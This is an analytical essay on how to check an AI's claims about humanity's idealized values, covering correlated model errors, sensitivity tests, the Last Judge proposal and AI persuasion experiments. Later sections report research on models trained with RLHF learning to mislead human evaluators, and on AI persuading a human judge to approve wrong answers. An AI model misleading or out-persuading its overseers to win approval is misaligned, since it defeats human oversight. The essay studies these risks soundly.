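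Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler (2011) estimated in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* that 24 models carried as much information as roughly eight independent ones. Models from different centres also shared errors, so keeping only one model per centre would not have made the remaining models independent.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models probably have more in common than climate models, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more when two models came from the same company. They also overlapped more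 when the two models were more accurate, even after the researchers allowed for company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that similarity increases with capability.

This is a problem for verifying answers about idealized reflection. A verifier would want to consult the most capable systems available, but agreement among those systems may be the weakest evidence that an answer is correct.

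Kohli had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors overlapped so much that the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, practically the same as the best single model, while independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so counting every departure from the human majority as an error is slightly harsh. But the models shared errors on the clearer pairs too, and asking them to reason step by step increased the overlap. By a rough estimate, panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent judges.

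An average correlation can also hide the most important cases, those in which every system is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 480 questions, and all 15 were wrong on 3.3% of them. A standard statistical model based on their average correlation predicted 0.11%, about a thirtieth of that. The gap remained when the pool contained only one model per developer. So the effective number may still make unanimous answers seem more reliable than they are.

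Forecasts of future events look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations overstate the problem, though. If two forecasters both give an event a 60% chance and it happens, both are off by 40 points, even if they reasoned well and independently.

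Some results are more encouraging. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data. The combinations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but as a panel they outperformed every individual one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement among separately trained models can be a better check on reasoning than a specially trained verifier, depending on how much the models' errors differ. By contrast, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%. But people need an answer key to identify the best model, and nobody has one for idealized reflection, whereas voting at least protects them from picking the worst model.

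Running one model many times is a poor substitute for running several different models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined data in which GPT-4.1, an older model, answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

### When systems agree about values

Without an answer key, researchers cannot calculate r for idealized reflection, so they have to use a value from other kinds of questions. Even in engineering, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence when the programs have to be extremely reliable.

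For values, the borrowed figure could easily be too low. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families had very similar moral profiles. Given six moral considerations to choose from, the models mostly chose care and fairness, and rarely sanctity or loyalty. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the reasons people and models gave for their judgements about moral dilemmas. Ten values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions of values, but only 35.2% of people's. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models portrayed moral views around the world as rather liberal and missed much of the disagreement between cultures. Training models on several languages did not clearly help.

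If five rival teams in 1800 had each trained an AI on everything printed in Europe up to then, all five AIs might have reported that people, on reflection, would deny women the vote. Even if the teams had been honest and had never spoken to each other, the AIs' agreement would have reflected little more than the opinions in the books. Today's systems might agree about the galaxies for a similar reason, since much of what people have written about settling space comes from a few decades of science fiction.

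Moral agreement between models may have explanations other than shared training. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Each developer's larger models departed further from the Americans' judgements than its smaller ones did. This may be what CEV would lead us to expect, since people who knew more might also move away from present opinion. It may also be that larger models have absorbed the outlook of their training material more thoroughly. Both explanations are compatible with the models agreeing.

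To help determine whether systems agree only because they learned the same opinions, developers could train some of them on very different material, such as texts from an earlier century or from a literature that had little contact with Europe's. If these systems reached the same conclusions as modern ones after simulated reflection, shared opinions would be a less likely explanation. But they would have less text to learn from, so they would probably make more mistakes of their own.

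### Are robust results more trustworthy?

Philosophers of science have argued about agreement between models since the 1960s. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". All models simplify, so any one model's result might come from its simplifications. Levins thought that if several models simplify in different ways and still give the same result, the result probably depends on the core assumptions they share.

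Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (1993) replied in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that if we knew one of the models was true, anything they all implied would have to be true. But if all of them are false, it is unclear why a shared result should be true, since it may come from a shared false assumption. Wendy Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) similarly found that agreement between current climate models did not by itself justify much more confidence in an interesting prediction.

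In *Model Robustness as a Confirmatory Virtue* (2015), Elisabeth Lloyd argues that climate models that agree about warming deserve more trust because they share a causal core, the effect of greenhouse gases, and scientists have separate evidence for that core and for many of the assumptions around it. This seems a good answer to Orzack and Sober for climate models. It helps much less with idealized reflection, because the core would have to be an account of how arguments change minds over centuries, and there is no well-tested account of that.

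In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Jonah Schupbach argues that another matching result adds support if it rules out a rival explanation for the earlier ones. So if five language models agree about the galaxies, a sixth adds very little. A statistical model fitted to records of how people changed their minds would add more, even if it were cruder, because it would not have the language models' biases, though it could inherit those of the records.

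### What to do when the systems disagree

Disagreement can prove more than agreement does. Suppose one system reports that 80% of extrapolated humanity would leave the galaxies unsettled, and another reports 45%, each with a range only a few points wide. If they are answering the same question, at least one range is wrong. Otherwise, the definition was ambiguous and the systems read it differently. (Two systems that give the same event different probabilities are another matter, since both may be reasonable if they have different evidence.)

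The organizers can find out which it is in a few steps:

1. They collect the answers before any team sees another's.
2. They have each system state in plain words the question it answered. Perhaps the second system counted robotic probes as settlement and the first did not.
3. They swap the readings and run both systems again. If the first now reports 45% and the second 80%, the disagreement came from the wording.
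4. If the systems still disagree on the same reading, the teams compare intermediate results to find where they part. If the cause is a choice that the definition leaves open, such as the order of the arguments, neither system has made a mistake.
5. If the definition leaves nothing open at that point, at least one system is wrong. The teams then look for a related prediction that they can test, for example how a real group would respond to the argument on which the systems disagree.

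Ron and colleagues found both kinds of problem in the AI-written programs. Many programs mistakenly used the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them. In other cases, the specification did not define how to measure an angle, and two reasonable methods gave different answers after rounding. The researchers could tell the mistakes from the ambiguities because they had a trusted reference program and could read the code. Without a reference program, the organizers would have to rely on swapping the readings, which fails if both systems misread the definition in the same way.

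A majority vote is also an unreliable way to settle a disagreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. The models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so a correct minority could easily look wrong.

A team whose system gives an unusual answer will also be tempted to look for errors only in its own work, and to stop looking once its answer matches the others. Agreement reached this way is not independent evidence, so the organizers should publish every team's first answer, each later change, and the reason for it.

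## Changing the wording, the order and the starting population

People can also change one input, such as the wording of the question, rerun the extrapolation with the same AI and see how much the answer changes. Modellers call this sensitivity analysis.

This kind of check suits idealized reflection because nobody has to know the right answer. If someone steps on a scale twice in a row and it reads 70 kg and then 76 kg, she knows the scale is faulty even if she doesn't know her weight. Similarly, if an AI reports that 80% of extrapolated humanity would "leave the galaxies unsettled" but only 60% would "refrain from settling the galaxies", at least one of the figures is wrong.

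This reasoning works only for changes that should not affect the answer. If the AI starts from different people, the answer may change for a good reason. Organizers therefore need to write down which changes should not affect the answer before the first run, because it is too easy to explain away an awkward result afterwards.

### Inputs that organizers can vary

The wording includes both the briefing material that the simulated people read and the final question. The order is harder to cover, because even ten arguments can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. Organizers could try a random sample of orders, plus a few that put the most disruptive material, such as the novel that turns altruists into egoists, very early or very late.

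They can also vary how the simulated people interact. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell", partly because other people's influence can make us nicer. But he would let the extrapolation leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show. Within those limits, people could talk in groups of six or six thousand, with neighbours or strangers, and the results might differ.

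### Whose minds, and from what date

Yudkowsky would start from everyone alive today, partly for fairness. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers writing a superintelligence who fear ruining the future by mistake. They ask what advice would protect the world from an equally sincere enemy with the same job. They would like to tell the enemy to extrapolate only Muslims, but he would never agree, so the best they can do is tell him to include everyone. They should then follow that advice themselves. The argument gives rival groups a reason to accept a shared starting population, but it doesn't show that this population leads to the best answer.

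He also wants to be able to correct mistakes. If the AI extrapolated each person separately and gave everyone their own wish, nobody could later revise the rules for how those wishes affect one another. A joint extrapolation can still lead to a switch to separate ones.

"Everyone alive" doesn't specify which mind each person starts with. An eighty-year-old woman with Alzheimer's could enter the extrapolation with her present mind or the mind she had at sixty. Yudkowsky suggests that humanity might eventually define a range of acceptable starting minds and require the others to grow into it, as a six-year-old might have to grow to eighteen before deciding what to become. But someone would first have to choose the population that makes this decision.

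The date of the starting population matters too. Yudkowsky points out that the America of 2000 would have horrified the America of 1800, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Those would have been their reactions before any extrapolation. If reflection corrects mistakes as it is supposed to, an AI that starts from the people of 1800 should eventually reach much the same views on race as one that starts from the people of 2000. If it doesn't, the result depends on the starting date, and people today would need some reason to think theirs is a good one.

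### How stable people's judgements are

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the first. Other participants were offered the same two programmes, described by how many people would die. They read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. Only 22% of them chose the first.

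Philosophers often use intuitions about hypothetical cases to test moral theories, so results like this worried them. Some replied that trained philosophers would be less easily swayed than the laypeople in most experiments. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defence and says it is fairly easy to test.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. One pair was Switch and Push. In Switch, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can save the five only by pushing a person into the trolley's path. Some participants read Switch first and others read Push first.

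People who read Switch first tend to accept diverting the trolley and then refuse to push anyone. People who have just rejected pushing are more reluctant to divert the trolley, so they more often judge the two acts alike. In *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, Schwitzgebel (2011) reports that 54% of philosophers judged the acts alike when Switch came first and 73% did when pushing came first. Among philosophers with a PhD who specialized in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%. The comparison groups shifted by similar amounts.

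A gap of 19 points means that, sampling error aside, at least 19% of philosophers would have answered differently if the cases had come in the other order. The order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This seems more important for idealized reflection than the shift in the answers, because someone who adopts a principle will use it to judge later cases, so the effect of an arbitrary order could grow instead of fading.

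Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether thinking longer reduces order and framing effects. They gave trolley cases and versions of the disease problem to hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy, and to a comparison group with degrees in other fields. Order and framing affected the philosophers at least as much as the others. Making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already knew the trolley problem or knew about this kind of framing.

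A short forced delay is much less than centuries of reflection. People who see both versions of the disease problem side by side can work out that they describe the same outcomes, and an idealized person would presumably notice this too. The experiments therefore don't establish that framing would still matter at the end of an ideal process, but they do show that when an AI learns from ordinary human judgements, even those of experts, the answers it learns from depend partly on the question's wording.

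### Repeatable answers from language models

Language models add instability of their own, although their answers can look very stable. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide which of two patients should receive a single kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model made the same 14 choices 60 times. People gave a minority answer 17.3% of the time, while the eight models in this comparison did so only 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when that was an option.

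One of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, preferred patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of what most people preferred. A model can therefore answer a question nearly the same way 60 times and still disagree with most people.

Rerunning one prompt many times doesn't test whether the answer depends on the wording, so someone who does this could easily mistake a fragile answer for a stable one. Dickerson and colleagues cite work by Schröder and others in which minor changes to a prompt substantially altered models' responses, even when developers had trained the models to imitate human judgements.

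The models in the kidney study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. When Dickerson and colleagues trained models on a small number of human decisions, the models expressed indecision more often, but still less reliably in the right cases than people did. An AI that is supposed to report "undetermined" when a definition fixes no answer would need to recognize those cases reliably.

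### Simulated reflection from different starting points

Philosophers have also simulated reflection directly, in a very simplified form. Many of them think people should form moral views by seeking reflective equilibrium. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe this process in *Reflective equilibrium*. You start with your initial views on a subject, try to systematize them with a few principles, and then adjust the views and principles until they fit together.

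Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned this into a computer program. Their main example has seven sentences, each of which a simulated person can accept, reject or leave open. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. The program works as follows:

1. It gives every combination of views and principles a score with three parts. These are how well the principles account for the views (35% of the score in this example), how much follows from how few principles (55%), and how close the views stay to the person's initial ones (10%).
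2. It holds the views fixed and picks the principles that score best.
3. It holds those principles fixed and picks the views that score best.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Beisbart and colleagues tried four sets of initial views. Three led to the same final position. The fourth contained sentences 3 to 7, which fit sentence 1 exactly as well as they fit sentence 2. It could lead to either of two equally good final positions, depending on a random choice inside the program.

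They then did their own sensitivity analysis. With 500 random sets of initial views, 95% of the runs ended in a position with the highest possible score. When they kept their examples and varied the three weights at random 500 times, 88% did. These figures suggest the method is good at finding a best position from a given start, but they don't measure how often different starts lead to the same position.

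Later simulations with the same model addressed that question using 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two random starting positions for each. Of the starting positions that could reach a full equilibrium, 77% could reach only one. But among the 2,444 pairs in which each starting position had a single full equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same in only 648, or about 27%. Reflection still brought the simulated people closer together on average. Real moral questions involve far more than a handful of sentences, which allows more ties and so more ways for reflection to end differently.

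In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated people who meet cases one at a time. Each person has a rule, made up of a typical case and a limit on how much other cases can differ from it and still count. If an intuition about a new case conflicts with the rule, the person can change the typical case or the limit, ignore the intuition, or come back to the case later. Everyone is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but ten simulated people who began with different rules reached close to ten different equilibria. People with the same initial rule often diverged too, and more so when they met the cases in different orders.

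Two features of this model probably exaggerate the effect of order. The simulated people can never reopen a case they have accepted or rejected, whereas a reflective person could change her mind. They also never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who did would agree much more quickly. CEV is about what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", so a better test would include conversation.

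Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared four variants of the model by Beisbart and colleagues. The results depended so heavily on the number of sentences and the weights that Freivogel and Cacean could draw no general conclusion about how well any variant performs. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 27% to human beings. The simulations do establish that flawless reasoning and a stable final position do not guarantee that everyone reaches the same position.

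*A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* raises the possibility that even a single person may have several equilibria, depending on the order in which she considers arguments, or none, if her conclusions keep changing as she reconsiders old arguments.

Yudkowsky saw that the same could happen to CEV as a whole. Different satisfactory initial definitions might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, or they might all lead to essentially the same one. He didn't mind if there were several endpoints, as long as each was a nice place to live. That attitude is reasonable for choosing a future but less helpful for checking an AI's report, because if there are several endpoints, a report that describes one of them as what people would conclude is misleading.

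### Eight runs of the galaxies question

Suppose organizers test the claim about the galaxies by varying three inputs, with two settings each. The AI starts from the people alive in 2026 or in 1926. The simulated people hear the case for waiting first or last. The question uses the phrase "leaving the galaxies unsettled" or "delaying settlement". This makes eight combinations, and the AI runs each once. The results below are invented.

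| Case for waiting | Wording | People of 2026 | People of 1926 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "Leaving unsettled" | 86% | 58% |
| First | "Delaying settlement" | 82% | 54% |
| Last | "Leaving unsettled" | 78% | 50% |
| Last | "Delaying settlement" | 74% | 46% |

The average of all eight runs is 66%. To find the effect of an input, the organizers compare the average of the four runs at one setting with the average of the four at the other:

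- *Population.* The averages are 80% and 52%, so the effect is plus or minus 14 points.
- *Order.* The averages are 70% and 62%, so the effect is plus or minus 4.
- *Wording.* The averages are 68% and 64%, so the effect is plus or minus 2.

The variance, which is the average squared distance from 66, is 14² + 4² + 2², or 216. The starting population contributes 196 of this, about 91%. The order contributes about 7% and the wording about 2%.

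The AI originally reported 80%, which is the average for the people of 2026. A reader who saw only that figure would not know that another population gives 52%, or that whether a majority of this second population favors waiting depends on the order and wording.

The organizers could have saved time by starting from one run and changing a single input at a time, which takes only four runs. But they might have missed interactions between inputs. If order moved the people of 1926 by plus or minus 8 points and the people of 2026 not at all, its average effect across the two populations would still be 4 points. Organizers who changed the order only for the people of 2026 would conclude that order makes no difference.

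The 91% figure also depends on which settings the organizers chose. If they had compared 2026 with 2025, the starting population might have had almost no effect, and order would then have accounted for about 80% of the remaining variance. The design also doesn't measure the effect of inputs that stayed fixed, such as how the simulated people interact. Varying that input too would double the number of runs, and testing ten inputs this way would take 1,024 runs.

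### What a change in the answer means

The four-point gap between the wordings may reflect a difference in meaning, since "delaying settlement" suggests that settlement will follow, while "leaving unsettled" doesn't. If the simulated people were responding to that difference, the AI made no mistake, and the organizers need to decide which question they meant. Otherwise, the gap looks like a computing error, because a change of phrasing alone shouldn't affect idealized people's answers.

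The eight-point gap for order could be an error, or the definition may not determine a single answer. One way to find out is to let the simulated people reflect for longer. If the gap is 16 points after a century, 8 after a thousand years and 4 after two thousand, the AI probably stopped too early. If it stays at 8 or grows, the definition may be at fault, and the designers would have to amend it, for example by prescribing an order or telling the AI to average over many random orders.

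Part of the gap between populations may be error, because the AI has much less information about the people of 1926, and most of what survives comes from those who wrote things down. But if the gap remains after better modelling, both figures can be correct, because the two groups would reach different conclusions. More computing wouldn't settle which group should count. This difference isn't what Yudkowsky calls spread, since each group's conclusion might be quite predictable.

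The organizers can now apply the rule that the AI should answer "undetermined" if two procedures that both satisfy the definition give results more than ten points apart. For the people of 2026 alone, the results range from 74% to 86%, a gap of 12 points. So if the definition leaves both order and wording open, the AI should have answered "undetermined" instead of reporting 80% with a range of 78% to 82%. If the definition fixes the wording, the gap falls to 8 points and the AI may report a figure, but with a wider range than it gave.

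Under CEV, the AI would likewise leave the problem pending instead of guessing if the spread was too high. In this example, that would look much like acting on the original answer, because the galaxies stay unsettled either way. But an AI that left the question pending would let people settle the galaxies as soon as somebody resolved the question, while an AI that trusted its 80% figure might hold people back for a thousand years.

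Even if nothing had moved the answer, the organizers would have had to be careful about trusting it, because a program that always prints "80%" would pass every test of this kind. Jang and colleagues' simulated Koreans came close to this. They ended up in roughly the same place wherever they started, mostly because of the models' own leanings.

Organizers should therefore also make changes that ought to move the answer. For example, they could tell the simulated people that every other galaxy will be out of reach in 200 years. If support for waiting hardly falls, the AI is probably not responding to arguments, and its stability in the other tests means little. Even an AI that responds sensibly could be wrong by the same amount every time. If it overestimates how cautious people become after long reflection, it might add 20 points to all eight results, and comparing them with one another would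 not reveal the error.

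## Letting people accept or reject the answer when the AI can persuade them

Someone who looks at the future the AI intends to bring about may notice an error that wouldn't show up when comparing the AI's results with one another. Yudkowsky considered giving this job to one person, whom he called the Last Judge.

### One person with an off switch

The programmers would choose the Last Judge for tolerance and broad-mindedness. Before the AI acts, the judge looks at the predicted outcome and returns one bit of information, 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. The judge cannot ask for a different outcome. Yudkowsky allows off switches but forbids steering wheels. In his view, programmers who adjust the outcome until they like it are taking over the world, while programmers who stop the AI leave humanity no worse off than before. (The second half of this assumes that nobody else is about to launch something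 worse.)

The decision could be very hard. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, extrapolated humanity concludes that infants have a right to go their own way instead of growing into what adults would call people. The judge sees the grieving parents, reads wise-sounding philosophical justifications, and has to decide whether this outcome is a reason to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky says that if he wrote down ten questions like this, he would not get all ten right.

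Yudkowsky worries that a judge would reject a good future. Someone from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would probably have pressed the off switch, and he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He thinks something about our future is bound to horrify us too, because things will get better. Perhaps people will have abandoned private property. A judge who stops the AI whenever an outcome is shocking would therefore stop good futures along with bad ones. Yudkowsky left open whether CEV needs a Last Judge.

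If the judge rejects the outcome, the programmers may want to try again with a different starting point, such as one idealized generic human instead of all of humanity. Each extra try gives them more influence over the result. Choosing one outcome from N takes log₂ N bits, so three tries amount to about 1.6 bits and sixteen tries to 4. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries. He says that going through acceptable outcomes until you find one you like is similar to gerrymandering. But the number of bits doesn't measure how much is at stake, since a single bit can decide between two very different futures.

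### Why a judge does not make up for a bad definition

*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a Last Judge does not make it less urgent to work out what an AI should aim at. It mostly discusses a version in which the judge is also produced by extrapolation, so an idealized version of a real person holds the off switch.

The post describes three simple ways this could fail. The switch might not work. Reckless people might remove it because they are sure their definition is correct. Sensible people might disable it after it has stopped the AI several times, because they conclude it is faulty and fear a rival is about to launch something terrible.

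A fourth failure can happen even if the switch works. Suppose the designers extrapolate a man called Steve to serve as the judge, but their procedure rests on a false assumption about what a human mind is. The result is a very intelligent being that is not really Steve. It understands what went wrong, but because it does not come from a human, it feels uncomfortable vetoing anything humans have started, so it approves the launch. The real Steve would not object either, because he doesn't see the flaw. The AI would not object because the flawed definition sets its goal.

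The details are far-fetched, but the general problem is plausible. If the same people define both the AI's aim and the judge, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. The post adds that designers might require the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it. This apparent safeguard favours judges who cannot see the procedure's flaws.

The post does not oppose having a judge. It compares one to a seatbelt, which helps a careful driver but endangers a driver who thinks it makes crashes harmless. An ordinary living judge would avoid Steve's problem, but she would have to assess conclusions that may be far beyond her understanding, and would probably need the AI to explain them.

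### When a yes is evidence

A judge's approval supports an answer only if she would probably have refused a wrong one. Suppose people initially give the AI's answer a 50% chance of being right, and the judge endorses 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, she would endorse 90 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Since 90 of the 120 endorsed answers are right, her approval raises confidence from 50% to 75%.

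Now suppose the AI is so persuasive that she approves 85% of wrong answers. She would approve 90 right answers and 85 wrong ones, so her approval raises confidence only to about 51% (90 out of 175). Her refusals become less informative too. An answer she refuses now has a 40% chance of being right (10 out of 25), up from 12.5% in the original case (10 out of 80).

| Right answers endorsed | Wrong answers endorsed | Confidence after a yes |
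|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 90% | 85% | 51% |
| 50% | 5% | 91% |
| 20% | 60% | 25% |

The third row describes a very strict judge. She rejects half of all right answers, but her approval is much more reliable. The last row might describe a judge from 1800 who accepts futures that resemble her own time, so her approval is evidence against an answer.

More judges would help only slightly if they all listened to the persuasive AI. About 20 would have to say yes independently to raise confidence back to 75%, and they would not be independent, because the same AI would have talked to all of them.

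Retries also weaken the evidence. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and the programmers show her three wrong ones, the chance that she accepts at least one is about 66%, assuming her decisions are independent. With sixteen wrong answers, it is over 99%.

### How persuasive AI is

The 85% figure is invented, but experiments give some idea of how persuasive an AI can be. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 6,923 people in Britain held almost 19,000 text conversations with an AI or a human persuader. In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

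| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters chose their own topics and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

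The AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

A Last Judge has to answer yes or no, so the share of people who changed sides may be more relevant. Of the participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In a fourth experiment, which measured behavior rather than opinions, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

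These participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about ordinary policies. A carefully chosen judge would know she was dealing with an AI and take the decision much more seriously. But the AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the topic, and nobody knows much about what humanity would conclude after centuries of reflection. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which telling people that an AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive.

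### Whether the truth has an advantage

Persuasive power would do no harm here if it worked much better for right answers than for wrong ones. The 2026 experiments could not test this directly, because the policies had no agreed right answer, but the researchers checked the persuaders' factual claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

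An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that more persuasive AI can be less accurate. The researchers had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people, and rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Across all conditions, 16.0% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 29.7% in the conditions the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive. When they told one model to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

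Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and inaccurate claims had no additional effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Models seem to start making inaccurate claims when they run out of accurate ones. An AI could therefore mislead a judge without trying to, just by giving her as much support for its answer as possible.

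To compare true and false conclusions directly, researchers need questions with known answers. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. By the researchers' fact-check, 91% of the theories were false, so arguing against them usually meant arguing for the truth.

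In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a model without its usual safeguards, belief fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger. A second experiment with the ordinary version of the model gave similar results.

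The true side did produce large shifts in belief more often. Belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of people who heard the case against the theory, but for only 7% of those who heard the case for it. If organizers counted only shifts this large as a yes, a yes would raise their confidence that the answer was right from 50% to roughly 70% (16 out of 23). But they would also discard about five out of six right answers. Costello and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, though they found the same pattern with newer models.

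They also told the AI to use only accurate information. It still lowered belief by about 11 points when it argued against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when it argued for one. Part of that increase came from true facts that the AI selected or presented misleadingly. The instruction would help against an AI that knows it is defending a wrong answer, but not against one that has made an honest mistake about idealized reflection, because that AI would believe it was telling the truth.

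### Training an AI to win approval

If developers reward an AI whenever a judge accepts its answer, it may learn to win her approval instead of finding the right answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train a model to give answers people are likely to approve of. They gave people three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long text, and ten minutes to judge a computer program.

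After the training, people approved of the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. If half the answers had been right, and people had accepted 90% of those both before and after the training, an accepted answer would have been right 69% of the time before and 58% after.

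Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these figures in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training an AI on human approval gives it an incentive to mislead people. The mathematics model that Kenton and colleagues trained against an AI judge is an example. The incentive is real, but the rise from 41% to 65% is not a reliable estimate of its size.

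### Arguing the other side, waiting, and keeping the AI quiet

One safeguard is to let the judge hear an equally good case for the opposite answer. Debate protocols in computer science use the same idea. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, an AI argued for a conspiracy theory, and its false claims were then rebutted in a second AI conversation. The rebuttal lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before either conversation. In a later experiment, the corrections did not weaken the effect of arguing against a theory, so they undid only the false persuasion.

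This is encouraging, but the researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them, and the second AI corrected claims that were actually false. In a debate about the outcome of idealized reflection, nobody could tell the judge which AI was misleading her. A capable opponent would also talk her out of some right answers, so the 90% would fall along with the 85%. A yes would still raise confidence to 67% if the two figures fell to 70% and 35%, but only to 53% if they fell to 50% and 45%.

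A simpler option is to wait before asking people to accept or reject the answer. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to an AI remained after a month. In their 2026 study, they asked participants about the policies again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

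A judge who waits ten months before answering might therefore be almost free of the AI's influence, if the AI could not contact her in the meantime. But these studies do not show that right conclusions last longer than wrong ones. If both fade equally, the judge returns to her earlier opinion, and someone from 1800 would again reject the year 2000. Waiting is also dangerous if people need the AI's help urgently.

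The AI could also make no argument for its answer and only show the judge what life would be like. This would fit Yudkowsky's view that an AI running CEV would harm people if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning. He wanted people to invent their own philosophies instead of taking answers from their extrapolated wishes.

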